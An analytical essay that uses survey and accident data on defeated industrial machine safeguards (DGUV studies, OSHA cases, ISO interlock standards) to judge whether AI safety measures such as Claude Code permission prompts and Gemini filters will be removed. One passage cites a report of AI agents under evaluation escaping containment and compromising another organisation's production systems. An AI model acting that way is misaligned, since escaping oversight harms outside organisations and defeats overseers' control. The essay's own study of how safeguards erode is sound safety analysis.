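# What disabled machine safeguards suggest about whether AI safety measures will be kept

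## What is being compared, and what is the argument?

An industrial robot usually works inside a fenced cell, and a switch on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. This protects whoever goes in, but it also halts production whenever a part gets stuck. Safety and OSHA News' *OSHA case study* reports an account by Jose Gonzalez, an official of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), of a 2015 inspection at an American car-parts plant. Managers there had bypassed the safety devices, so the robots kept moving when the cells were open. Workers went in to free jammed parts before the robot delivered the next one. They told Gonzalez that they were trying to meet production deadlines and that someone had shown them how to bypass the equipment. The deadlines came from the car assembly plant that bought the parts and kept few of them in stock. A robot hit one worker,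 who escaped with a bruised arm.

Companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) now have safety measures, and many of these also take time, cost money or reduce capability. If people disable machine safeguards that slow the work, they may do the same to AI safety measures. Whether the factory record is a good guide depends on how alike the two cases are.

### Safeguards and safety measures

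A safeguard is a guard, interlock or sensing device that keeps people away from a machine's dangerous movement or stops the movement. The fence around the robot is a guard, and the gate switch is an interlock. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013), the international standard on interlocks, defines an interlock as a device that keeps a machine's dangerous functions from operating in certain conditions, usually whenever a guard is open. An interlocked guard must keep those functions from running while it is open, trigger a stop command if someone opens it while they are running, and allow them to run again once it is closed. Closing the gate must not by itself start the robot, since a colleague may still be inside.

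Defeating a safeguard means deliberately disabling it or getting round it, for one task or permanently. In 2013, ISO defined defeating only for interlocks, as any action that makes one inoperative or bypasses it and results in people using the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary safety measures. The final draft of the next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), adds "reasonably foreseeable" to the definition, which means designers should expect defeating and plan for it.

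An AI safety measure is anything people do to lower the risk from an AI system, such as tests, filters, monitoring, human approval or a delay. One example is the permission prompt in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. (An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and can act on computers or machines.) Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

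The safety cost is the time, money, output or capability that people give up because a measure is in place. For the permission prompt, it is mostly interruption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "a lot of clicking" followed by approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. For machine safeguards, it can be money. When OSHA (2016) cited Daeil USA, an Alabama car-parts maker, the agency's area director said managers repeatedly called it "too expensive" to fix the hazards.

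The gate switch stops the robot whether or not anyone is paying attention, but the permission prompt protects only a user who reads it. The prompt can therefore stop working even if no one removes it.

### Who can remove what

The machine operator corresponds to the AI user, the person who works with the system. The plant manager corresponds to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use, and the machine builder corresponds to the developer, the company that builds the model. OSHA's technical manual on industrial robots adds an integrator, a firm that fits the robot into a customer's production line, and notes that some builders and some employers do this themselves. Firms that build products on another company's model do similar work, and it is simplest to count them as deployers. The roles overlap in AI too. Anthropic develops the Claude models, sells Claude Code and has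 its own engineers use it.

On the factory floor, an operator can defeat any safeguard within reach, including the gate switch. A manager can order, tolerate or forbid this, and can also change the robot's safety settings. The builder decides which safeguards the machine has and how awkward they are to work with, but has little control after the sale. *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), says that under German rules builders and operating companies share a legal duty to ensure that machines are safe, and that a machine counts as unsafe if it gives people a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards.

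In AI the controls are layered. A Claude Code user can choose a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, but Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that lets the deployer's administrators block this mode. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that the organisation's settings override the individual's, apart from a few exceptions where a stricter individual setting still applies. The deployer also controls content filters. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains that a company building an app on Google's Gemini models can loosen or turn off filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Only Google can change the models' built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

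A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control over the model's safeguards, whereas a machine builder gives up that control when it sells the machine. A developer that publishes its model for others to run also gives up much of this control. When the developer runs the model itself, the developer, not the user, can disable the measures against the gravest harms, and it has its own commercial reasons to see them as a burden.

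The person operating a machine is also not always the one who wanted its safeguards disabled. At the car-parts plant, managers had bypassed the devices under pressure from a customer's schedule, and workers took the risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI companies could learn from past disasters, warns that operators and users still tend to be blamed. One of its examples is a crash of a self-driving Uber car. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim. Anyone counting removals of AI safety measures should therefore ask who removed each one and who set any deadline that led to it.

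### Five meanings of removal

The most obvious way to defeat a safeguard is to switch it off. The managers of the car-parts plant did this with the safeguards on their robots, and users do it with Claude Code when they run it in the mode that skips permission prompts.

Weakening leaves the measure running at lower strength. A robot's safety functions can limit its speed and position, and someone can alter those limits after installation. OSHA's manual suggests that employers compare checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to see whether the settings have changed since the last inspection. The check is useful because raising a robot's speed limit doesn't change its fence or gate. In AI, a deployer can weaken a Gemini filter by changing its threshold so that it blocks only content with a high rating for harm, instead of content rated medium or high.

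A measure can also cover fewer cases while keeping its full strength in the rest. Some robot cells have a sensor that detects people, and engineers can deactivate it during part of the robot's cycle, which OSHA's manual calls muting. Extending the muted part narrows the protection. A deployer similarly narrows protection by turning off the Gemini harassment filter and leaving the other filters unchanged.

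Rewriting a safety rule changes what counts as complying with it. OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics* describes a worker who entered a cage to free a jammed robot arm. Following the employer's normal practice, nobody had locked out the equipment (cut its power and locked it off). The worker tripped an electric eye, and the robot struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease. The employer maintained that lockout was unnecessary because the robot could not move once the gate was open. In AI, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would no longer ask the user about each action. Instead, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, would review them.

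Finally, a company may never install the measure. Michigan State University's *Case 135* describes a foreman who entered a robot's cell to clean sensors and died when the arm pinned him in a press. He had not locked out the robot, and there were no barriers where he entered. Google's *Safety settings* describes a much milder AI counterpart. Gemini's adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers the model's own behaviour safe enough for most uses. A deployer that does nothing runs without them, though the built-in protections still apply.

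Not every change of these kinds makes people less safe. Muting is an ordinary part of robot design. Google gives the example of a company writing video-game dialogue, which may reasonably accept more content rated as dangerous. The new Claude Code default is a harder case. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may take less care in an artificial environment than with their own files. Anthropic had earlier conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The change therefore adds protection for users who approve commands without reading them, but may reduce it for those who read each one. In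 the argument below, a change counts as removal only if it reduces protection.

### The argument

1. The measure has a cost that someone feels every day.
2. Whoever feels the cost can remove the measure.
3. The harm that the measure prevents is rare, delayed or falls on others.
4. People often removed measures like this from machines.
5. So people will often remove AI measures like this, unless something prevents it.

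This is an argument by analogy, and it depends mostly on which measures count as "like this", which the first three premises define. An AI measure falls outside the argument if it imposes almost no burden, or if nobody who bears the burden can tamper with it. In either case, the record on machine safeguards gives no reason to expect the measure's removal.

Comparing work with and without the measure would show how much it slows people down day to day and how many harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic reports that programmers at Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. That suggests the old prompts slowed work considerably, but people who adopt a faster mode may have been more productive to begin with.

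Settings, contracts and physical access determine whether the party burdened by a safety measure can remove it. A user annoyed by Gemini's built-in protections cannot remove them, but Google could if they were losing it customers.

Incident records are evidence of how rare, delayed or distant the harm is. A minor injury, such as the bruised arm at the car-parts plant, can let a practice continue. Other injuries are fatal. In June 2016 Regina Allen Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered a robotic station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her, according to OSHA's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). In AI, the record is changing. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in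 material that an AI agent reads, while it had caused no headline-grabbing economic harm. By July 2026 AI agents had done a different kind of damage. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that agents under evaluation had escaped containment and compromised another organisation's production systems. If such incidents become frequent and hurt the companies responsible, the third premise gets weaker.

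The evidence on machines comes from surveys, inspections and accident files. ISO (2007) stated that operators "often try to defeat" interlocks, and safety experts cited by DGUV estimate that people tamper with safeguards, temporarily or permanently, on a quarter of all machines. Gonzalez believes that 99.9% of companies do not behave like the plant in his story. Both figures can be right, since a company that acts in good faith may still have a few defeated switches on its floor. The argument depends on the removal rate among safeguards that meet the first three premises, which neither figure measures directly. That rate could be well above a quarter, because the estimate for all machines includes safeguards that don't hinder anyone's work.

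Extending the argument from machines to AI requires evidence of which AI safety measures developers, deployers and users have dropped, and which they have kept even when keeping them was burdensome. Past disasters are weaker evidence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* finds the same slow drift in three of them, as people under production pressure learned to accept mounting warnings, and argues that the same pressure leads AI companies to treat safety work as "friction". But cases chosen because they ended badly cannot show how often organisations under such pressure corrected themselves in time.

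The weak form of the conclusion is that people will remove many AI safety measures that burden them. The strong form is that no such measure will last. The machine record cannot support the strong form, since the experts estimate that three-quarters of machines still have their safeguards intact. If a developer kept even one burdensome AI safety measure for years under commercial pressure, that would refute the strong form. The weak form could still be true, and testing it would require counting how many measures are kept and how many are dropped.

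Even a count will show little if every exception can be explained away with the words "unless something prevents it". Anyone who uses the argument to predict has to specify beforehand what would prevent removal, such as an inspector or a setting that the user cannot change, and then check whether measures without such protection disappear more often than measures with it.

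## How often are machine safeguards disabled?

No one appears to have counted the defeated safeguards in a whole industry. German accident insurers considered a count for a research project that began in 2003, but the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. The project's report, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), explains that checking every firm would have occupied the insurers' staff for years, and would have worked only if firms let inspectors see the machines as they normally ran. The researchers therefore asked people who knew the factories to estimate how common defeated safeguards were.

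### What the 37% figure counts

In a short questionnaire, 940 people estimated what percentage of machine safeguards were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. Their answers averaged 14.11% and 22.72%, or just under 37% in total. They filled in the questionnaire in spring and summer 2004, many of them while attending courses at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the others came from production or management.

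Later accounts differ on whether the 37% refers to machines or safeguards. DGUV stated in a press release on the report that at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines were affected. But the questions in the questionnaire, which Apfeld and colleagues reprint, are about safeguards, so the press release has the unit wrong. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, who all worked on the study, also give their percentages for protective equipment in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006).

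A machine counts as affected if even one of its safeguards is defeated, so the share of affected machines will usually be higher than the share of defeated safeguards, as long as machines have similar numbers of safeguards. Suppose that ten machines have three safeguards each, and that people have defeated 11 of the 30, or 37%. At least four machines are then affected, and all ten could be if the defeated safeguards are spread out.

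The estimates varied widely. For permanent defeating, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average itself, so many respondents must have put the rate close to zero while others put it far above 14%. Inspectors also gave higher figures than companies' own safety specialists. Winfried Kumm, who was responsible for safety at Audi's Neckarsulm plant, told the researchers that people had probably defeated safeguards there too, but that Audi's experience did not confirm such high rates. He was judging by the known cases, and there may have been others.

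The project's second, longer questionnaire was for inspectors from the accident insurers that now belong to DGUV. They filled it in when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when employees pointed one out, and they documented 202 cases. The main types of machine were machining centres, presses, and computer-controlled milling machines and lathes. Every machine in the sample had a defeated safeguard, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common defeating is. But defeating was not confined to old equipment, as 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later.

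It also suggests that some safeguards respondents describe as temporarily defeated may stay that way for a long time. When someone had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, in 69% of cases nobody restored it before the machine went back to automatic running. That figure is probably too high for defeating in general, because an inspector is much more likely to find a safeguard that has been out of action for months than one that is out for ten minutes a week. About 5% of the operators did not know that they were working at a machine with a defeated safeguard.

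Other people usually knew about the defeated safeguards. The firm tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the cases, and in about 14% it expected operators to do it. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown how, and ten machines had arrived with the means to do it. The inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, though they could not attribute all of these to the defeated safeguard. Most of the machines had no reported harm, which fits the premise that the harm a safeguard prevents is rare.

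### The survey of 2020 to 2022

The accident insurers' Institute for Occupational Safety and Health repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022, and DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the results. To reach safety experts at companies that operate machinery, the institute distributed 16 questions at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and online periodicals, and through social media advertisements. It kept the questionnaire under five minutes to encourage responses, and received 839. Almost 70% of respondents were in-house or external safety professionals, and another 15% were safety delegates. Most had more than ten years' experience.

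On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they supervised. This included 17.2% where the safeguards were defeated temporarily, only for certain tasks, and 10% where they were defeated permanently. Most of the temporary cases will not coincide, so the share of machines with a defeated safeguard at any given moment should be between 10% and 27.2%.

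The 27.2% is an average of people's answers, so someone who looks after five machines counts as much as someone who looks after five hundred. Because respondents from small firms gave higher estimates than those from large ones, the share of all German machines may well be lower.

The estimate varied by industry. It was 39.6% in wood and metal firms, 22.4% in the raw materials and chemical industry, and 23.6% in the group that covers energy, textiles, electrical goods and media products. The institute did not report estimates for the other sectors because each had fewer than 100 respondents, which it considered too few.

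When asked which tasks most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% named setting up and adjusting the machine, and 51.1% named repairs. These percentages don't measure how often workers defeat a safeguard during each task. The order is believable, though, because the 2004 respondents gave much the same answer. Each could name three kinds of work, and Lüken and colleagues report that clearing faults came first with 423 mentions, followed by setting up with 372. All these tasks require someone to get close to a machine that may need to move.

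The institute also asked whether a superior had known of a case in which a safeguard was defeated. The answer was "yes" in 50.7% of responses, and only 16.9% of respondents could rule it out. One known case in a company was enough for a "yes", so the figure doesn't show what share of defeated safeguards superiors knew about.

Some safeguards were defeated before the customer's workers had started using the machine. About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards at the respondent's company, while 31.1% were sure that this had not happened there. They most often mentioned installation, test runs and commissioning as the occasions. Several said that the manufacturer's fitters had given instructions on how to defeat safeguards.

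About a quarter of respondents (25.7%) knew of an accident in their companies caused by a defeated safeguard, and another 27.1% knew of a near miss. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, puts the number of injuries from defeated safeguards in Germany at roughly 10,000 a year, some of them fatal. That number is hard to check. Apfeld and colleagues found that the insurers' accident statistics did not record whether someone had defeated a safeguard.

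### Has defeating become rarer?

In the later survey, 57.3% of the experts said that fewer machines were affected than ten years before, 18.5% said more, and 24.2% had seen no change. The majority might be right, because DGUV notes that new rules since the 2006 report have obliged both manufacturers and operating companies to remove incentives for defeating safeguards and to take steps against it.

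The estimates themselves are less clear.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Permanently defeated | Temporarily defeated | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2004 | Safeguards, mainly metalworking | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| Inspectors, 2004 | Safeguards, mainly metalworking | 15% | 23% | 38% |
| Company safety specialists, 2004 | Safeguards, mainly metalworking | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| All, 2020–2022 | Machines, all sectors | 10% | 17% | 27% |
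| Wood and metal firms, 2020–2022 | Machines | not given | not given | 40% |

By the closest comparison available, defeating safeguards has not become less common in almost two decades. The 2004 estimate for metalworking was 37%, and the later figure for wood and metal firms is 39.6%. The later figure of 27% is not directly comparable with the 2004 estimate because it includes industries in which defeating is less common.

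However, the 37% from 2004 is a share of safeguards, while the later 39.6% is a share of machines. If people had defeated 37% of safeguards in 2004, the share of affected machines was probably higher. It could have been 50% or more, in which case 39.6% would be a real improvement. The groups surveyed also don't match exactly. The later one includes woodworking, and 384 of the 2004 questionnaires came from courses the insurer ran for precision and electrical engineering. The two surveys are consistent with either a decline or no change, so only the experts' impressions support the belief in a decline.

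Those impressions deserve some caution, because safety professionals were judging a trend that they are employed to bring about. They also compared the present with about 2010, which leaves out the years just after the first study.

### How far to trust the estimates

Both surveys collected opinions, and the resulting estimates could be too high or too low. People who stop at a trade-fair stand or click on an advertisement about defeating safeguards have probably seen it happen and worry about it, which would push the estimates up. But safety staff can only report what they notice. In the sample of 202 machines, more than 90% of the defeated safeguards could quickly be put back in order, so a worker who expects a visit from the safety officer has time to restore them first. Surveying more people would fix neither problem. The average for permanent defeating in 2004 already had a standard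 error of only half a percentage point, but that measures how precisely the researchers know the average opinion, which may still be wrong.

Both surveys also come from one country, with its own insurers, inspectors and rules. Research from Britain also suggests that disabling safeguards is common, but it cannot be used to estimate a rate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, commissioned *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* (RR974), a study of computer-controlled machine tools. Managers, supervisors and operators in the study described defeating interlocks as commonplace, or "the norm". It was common on "semi-CNC" machines, which are typically manual machines with computer control added or machines with limited computer functions. People defeated interlocks for tasks such as setting up, testing new programs, and removing metal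 shavings and rough edges.

HSE warns that the research was small and may not hold for British engineering as a whole. Procter adds, in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, that it was qualitative and covered small and medium-sized firms. Procter, who runs a company that makes machine guards, still finds it striking how common the practice was. When everyone in a group calls a practice normal, that shows it can become normal in workshops like theirs, but not how many workshops this has happened in.

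Even if the German estimates are roughly right, people leave the safeguards alone on most machines. In the later survey, on average, almost three-quarters of machines have no safeguard defeated even for a short task, and nine in ten have none permanently disabled. In wood and metal firms, too, about 60% of machines are unaffected. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people often remove safeguards, if "often" means on a sizeable minority of machines.

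Neither survey separates safeguards that hinder work from those that don't, so we don't know how often the ones that do are disabled. The rate could be very high. But if many of the intact safeguards are as irritating as a gate that stops the whole cell, many workers put up with them every day.

### Robots

Research on robots has concentrated on accidents, and accident records are a poor source for estimating how often safeguards are disabled. They may show that someone had defeated a safeguard before an injury, but they leave out every case where someone defeated a safeguard and nobody was hurt.

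*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that American employers file with OSHA. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these and caused 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other accidents involved mobile robots. Sanders and colleagues take the findings as evidence that guards and collision-avoidance systems are needed, but a guard may be needed either because someone removed it or because it was never installed.

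In Japan, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that the most common cause of robot accidents was people entering the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. This resembles the German answers about fault clearance and repair. But a technician can enter the area without defeating a safeguard, either through a gap where no one installed a barrier or by using a mode that the manufacturer provided for the purpose. The robot may also move because its controls fail. Retsch, writing in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of occupational safety, cites older Japanese investigations that attributed more than half of robot accidents to faults in the control system's circuits.

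Some robots have no gate to bypass. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms in collaborative applications, where people and robots share a workspace. To classify such cases, researchers need to know what protection was in place. Kim (2021), in a thesis on industrial robot accidents, recorded for fatal cases whether there was a safety fence and whether the entrances had safety measures. Those records distinguish missing safeguards from existing ones, but establishing that someone deliberately disabled a safeguard usually takes an on-site investigation.

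### The death at Ajin USA

American authorities investigated in unusual detail the death of Regina Allen Elsea, the temporary worker killed by a robot in Alabama in 2016. She worked for Ajin USA in Cusseta, which stamped metal parts for Hyundai and Kia. Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023) notes that she had been there for only about three months. On 18 June, she and her colleagues entered the cell, which contained several robots and other machines, to clear the sensor fault. The robotic arm struck her, and she died the next day.

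American law requires employers to have a lockout procedure for servicing machines, and Ajin had written one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the company knew that its supervisors had not effectively enforced the procedure for at least two years.

According to the Justice Department, in the last 15 minutes before the accident workers went into cells at least five times to deal with faults without locking out the machinery, while their supervisors were present. No supervisor stopped or reprimanded them, and on two other occasions supervisors went in themselves without locking anything out. When the arm struck Elsea, several people were inside the cell and none had followed the lockout procedure.

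OSHA cited Ajin for failing to use the procedure, letting workers into a robotic cell without it, and not providing the locks it required. OSHA also cited two staffing agencies, including the one that had hired Elsea, for not making sure their workers had locks. So a worker who wanted to follow the rule may not have had a lock to use. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard. A federal court fined the company $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. During three years of probation, Ajin had to carry out weekly inspections overseen by an outside auditor.

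OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in separate civil penalties, which Ajin contested for years. In February 2023 an administrative law judge upheld most of the violations, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2023) put the amount due at more than $1.3 million.

Ajin's workers and supervisors skipped the lockout procedure. Neither OSHA nor the Justice Department describes anyone disabling an interlock, and although OSHA also cited Ajin for improper machine guarding, the guilty plea concerned lockout alone. In South Australia, a computer-controlled machine tool trapped a worker and broke several ribs. SafeWork SA inspectors found that someone had overridden the interlock that should have kept the door closed while the machine was running. This was defeating a safeguard in the strict sense, though the machine was not a robot. The car-parts plant that Gonzalez inspected in 2015 had both robots and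 safety devices that managers had bypassed.

Skipping a procedure is easier than defeating a device. It takes no tools and leaves nothing for an inspector to find, and each person who enters the cell has to decide again whether to follow the procedure. The Ajin case involved a skipped procedure, so it is not evidence of how often people disable safeguards. It is more relevant to AI safety measures that depend on someone carrying out a step every time, such as reading a permission prompt before approving it.

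## Why do workers and managers disable them?

People usually leave a safeguard alone if it doesn't get in their way. IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers (DGUV), drew this conclusion from the 2006 study and used it to develop a method for finding the safeguards that people will be tempted to defeat. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains the method, and the 2013 edition of the interlock standard ISO 14119 includes it as guidance for machine designers.

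### Measuring the incentive

For each safeguard, someone who knows the machine lists the tasks that people do there, from setting up to cleaning. They then check whether each task is allowed in the operating mode that people use for it, and whether people can do it without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive to defeat the safeguard is high, and IFA's *A new app* (2018) classes the machine as unsafe whatever the rest of the assessment shows.

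If both answers are yes, the assessor imagines the safeguard is gone and scores what the worker would gain as nothing, a slight benefit or a clear benefit. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, reproduces the standard's list of possible gains, which include faster work, a better view, less physical effort, fewer interruptions and room for larger workpieces. The incentive counts as present if there is even one slight benefit, and as low if there is none.

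One example is a computer-controlled milling machine that stops whenever someone opens its sliding door. The answers below are invented, but they are based on complaints that British operators made in the HSE study.

| Task | Allowed in this mode? | Possible with the interlock working? | Gain from defeating it | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a proven program | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
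| Clearing metal shavings | Yes | Yes | Clear: no waiting for the machine to stop | Present |
| Testing a new program | Yes | No: the window is too scratched to see the tool | Not scored | High |

The machine's overall rating is high because the worst task determines it. DGUV rules out averaging across tasks because people who defeat a safeguard for one task may not restore it afterwards. A machinist who disables the door switch on Monday to test a program may still be working without it on Friday, on a job that the door doesn't hinder.

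A rating of "present" means only that someone would benefit from disabling the safeguard. According to DGUV, whether anyone does so also depends on how much the obstruction bothers the individual and on what the company tolerates. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012) recommends adding up the scores for the different benefits, because several small benefits may together tempt someone.

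DGUV also says that the likelihood of someone defeating an unsuitable safeguard is directly proportional to the benefit of doing so. The evidence doesn't support such a precise claim, because the inspectors in the 2006 study documented only machines with a defeated safeguard.

Better evidence supports the general idea that people defeat safeguards more often when they hinder work. In DGUV's 2020–2022 survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said this of protective devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance. Some of these devices may also be harder to defeat, which would widen the gap.

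*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) compared different activities on the same machine. Five safety practitioners at four Quebec plants assessed 37 activities on 18 machines, using a list of 72 possible incentives for bypassing safeguards. Workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities. This rate is not typical, because the practitioners chose machines on which they knew of bypassing.

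One of the machines was a conveyor inside an interlocked enclosure. Workers bypassed the interlock to clear jams, but not for weekly cleaning or preventive maintenance. The practitioners noted for both jams and cleaning that the interlock was easy to disable and that management was not committed to stopping workers from doing so, so these conditions can't explain why workers bypassed it only for jams. For jams alone, the practitioners also noted that using the safeguard took too much time and that workers wanted to remove fallen products quickly without interrupting production. This fits IFA's reasoning, but the practitioners knew that workers had bypassed the interlock for jams and may have looked harder for reasons in that case.

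### Why the bypass seems safe

The benefit of a bypass is immediate, while the injury may never come, and this misleads people. As an invented example, suppose the machinist opens the milling machine's door to clear shavings 40 times a shift, 220 shifts a year, and each opening takes 30 seconds. A working bypass would save about 73 hours a year over those 8,800 openings.

Suppose one bypass in 100,000 injures the machinist. With 8,800 bypasses a year, the machinist can expect 0.088 injuries a year, or about one every 11 years. The chance of getting through the first year unhurt is 92%, and the chance of getting through the first five is 64%.

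The machinist can learn very little about the risk from a year without injury. Even if the risk were ten times higher, at one in 10,000, the chance of an injury-free year would be 41%. But the machinist sees on the first day that defeating the safeguard saves 20 minutes a shift. Lüken and colleagues describe this pattern in German factories, where people who defeated safeguards often suffered no bad consequences, and the faster pace of work encouraged more defeating. They also found that operators rated the danger from a defeated safeguard much lower than inspectors did.

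Procter reports that operators in the HSE study generally knew the hazards but trusted their experience. They believed they could work safely without guards by keeping their distance and running the machine slowly. Such precautions probably lower the risk, but operators can't tell by how much from years without an accident.

*Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes an experienced British machinist who reached into a milling machine with a stick to clear shavings. The machinist's hand slipped, and the rotating cutter almost severed an index finger. An HSE inspector found that the door's interlock had not been working for at least two years. At the invented rate above, a machinist would have an 84% chance of going two years without an injury.

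A company with ten such machines should expect an injury about every 14 months, so it can learn more than one machinist can. But it would have to record which injuries involved a defeated safeguard, and managers who approved the bypass may not want that record.

### When someone else gets hurt

The decision also depends on who bears the losses from an injury. Suppose that treatment, lost production and the harm to the person together equal 2,000 hours of work. The bypass then causes an expected loss of 176 hours a year and saves 73, so the company and the worker together are worse off.

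Even when everyone judges the danger correctly, the bypass can appear worthwhile to a manager who keeps the whole saving but bears only a quarter of the loss. The manager's expected loss is 44 hours, so the bypass appears to gain 29 hours a year. If someone else bears the entire loss, it appears to gain all 73.

SHP's *Safety guards were “deliberately defeated”, court hears* (2015) reports that a British court fined H. Mullins (Earby) Limited, a maker of precision components, which had deliberately compromised its machine guards to help production. An inspector had found the interlocks defeated that February.

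Unlike the manager, a machinist on an hourly wage risks a finger and gains little from the time saved, most of which goes to the employer as extra output. Saved time alone therefore doesn't explain why workers defeat safeguards on their own initiative. They may have a quota to meet, want a supervisor's approval, or be tired of waiting for the door.

### Pressure and habit

HSE groups the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones. In research on behaviour, predisposing influences are the beliefs and attitudes people bring to a decision, enabling influences make the action possible, and reinforcing influences reward it afterwards. The details Procter reports fit this scheme well. Confidence in their own experience predisposed operators to defeat interlocks, and perhaps so did some people's view that guards were there to protect machine designers who wanted to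 claim compliance. Older machines enabled the practice because their interlocks tended to be easier to defeat. The time saved reinforced it, as did supervisors and managers who knowingly ignored it.

These influences act on an operator at one machine. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how a whole organisation can move towards an accident without anyone intending it. Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes work as having three limits. The company fails financially beyond one limit, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond another, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

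Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do their work to avoid overload. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safety. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they tend to keep the cheaper and easier ones. Campaigns for a safety culture counter these pressures, so work need not cross the limit, but Rasmussen thinks work will very likely drift towards it when the pressures are strong.

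The drift is hard to notice because safety often depends on several protections controlled by different people. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People with separate responsibilities, such as cargo, passengers and sailing schedules, had each tried to save money or time, and none could see how much protection the others had left in place. Similarly, at a robot cell, a supervisor might let workers skip lockout because the gate has an interlock, while a technician disables the interlock because everyone is supposed to use lockout.

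Rasmussen drew on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his model can't show how often drift ends in disaster. It does explain why punishing the last person to break a rule may change little, since someone else will be under the same pressure the next day.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the Challenger disaster to study how people stop recognising a danger. The space shuttle broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers made repairs that seemed to work, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review started from the damage accepted at the previous one, so the standard slipped gradually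 without anyone deciding to abandon it.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Her *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle showed anomalies on every mission, so damaged O-rings did not stand out as a warning until after the accident.

People now often use Vaughan's term for rule-breaking that has become routine because nothing bad has happened. At NASA, though, Vaughan found no broken rules and no one who knowingly gambled with lives, according to Psych Safety's summary of her book. A machinist who disables a door switch knows it no longer works, so Vaughan's account is less useful for explaining that first decision than for explaining why the switch stays disabled in the years that follow. A new employee finds the switch already disabled and learns the job that way, and a manager who was once uneasy about it has seen hundreds of shifts pass without an injury.

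### Does tolerance cause defeating?

The 2020–2022 survey of German safety experts found more defeated safeguards in firms where superiors tolerated defeating, as would be expected if managers' attitudes matter. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated safeguard where superiors tolerated defeating at least in some circumstances, compared with 22.9% where they did not. For permanently defeated safeguards, the estimates were 10.9% and 5.7%.

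Accidents followed the same pattern. In the tolerant companies, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9% in the others. The question was whether such an accident had ever happened, so these figures are the share of respondents who knew of at least one, although DGUV calls them accident rates. A company with one accident in twenty years counts the same as a company with one every year.

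DGUV takes the results as a sign that managers have a huge influence. They probably have some, since a supervisor who objects makes defeating a safeguard riskier for the worker. But the survey can't establish how much of the difference managers caused, because DGUV inferred tolerance from whether a superior had known of a defeated safeguard. The more defeated safeguards a company has, the more likely a superior is to know of one, even if managers everywhere have the same attitude. An accident also brings an investigation, which may be what reveals that a superior knew.

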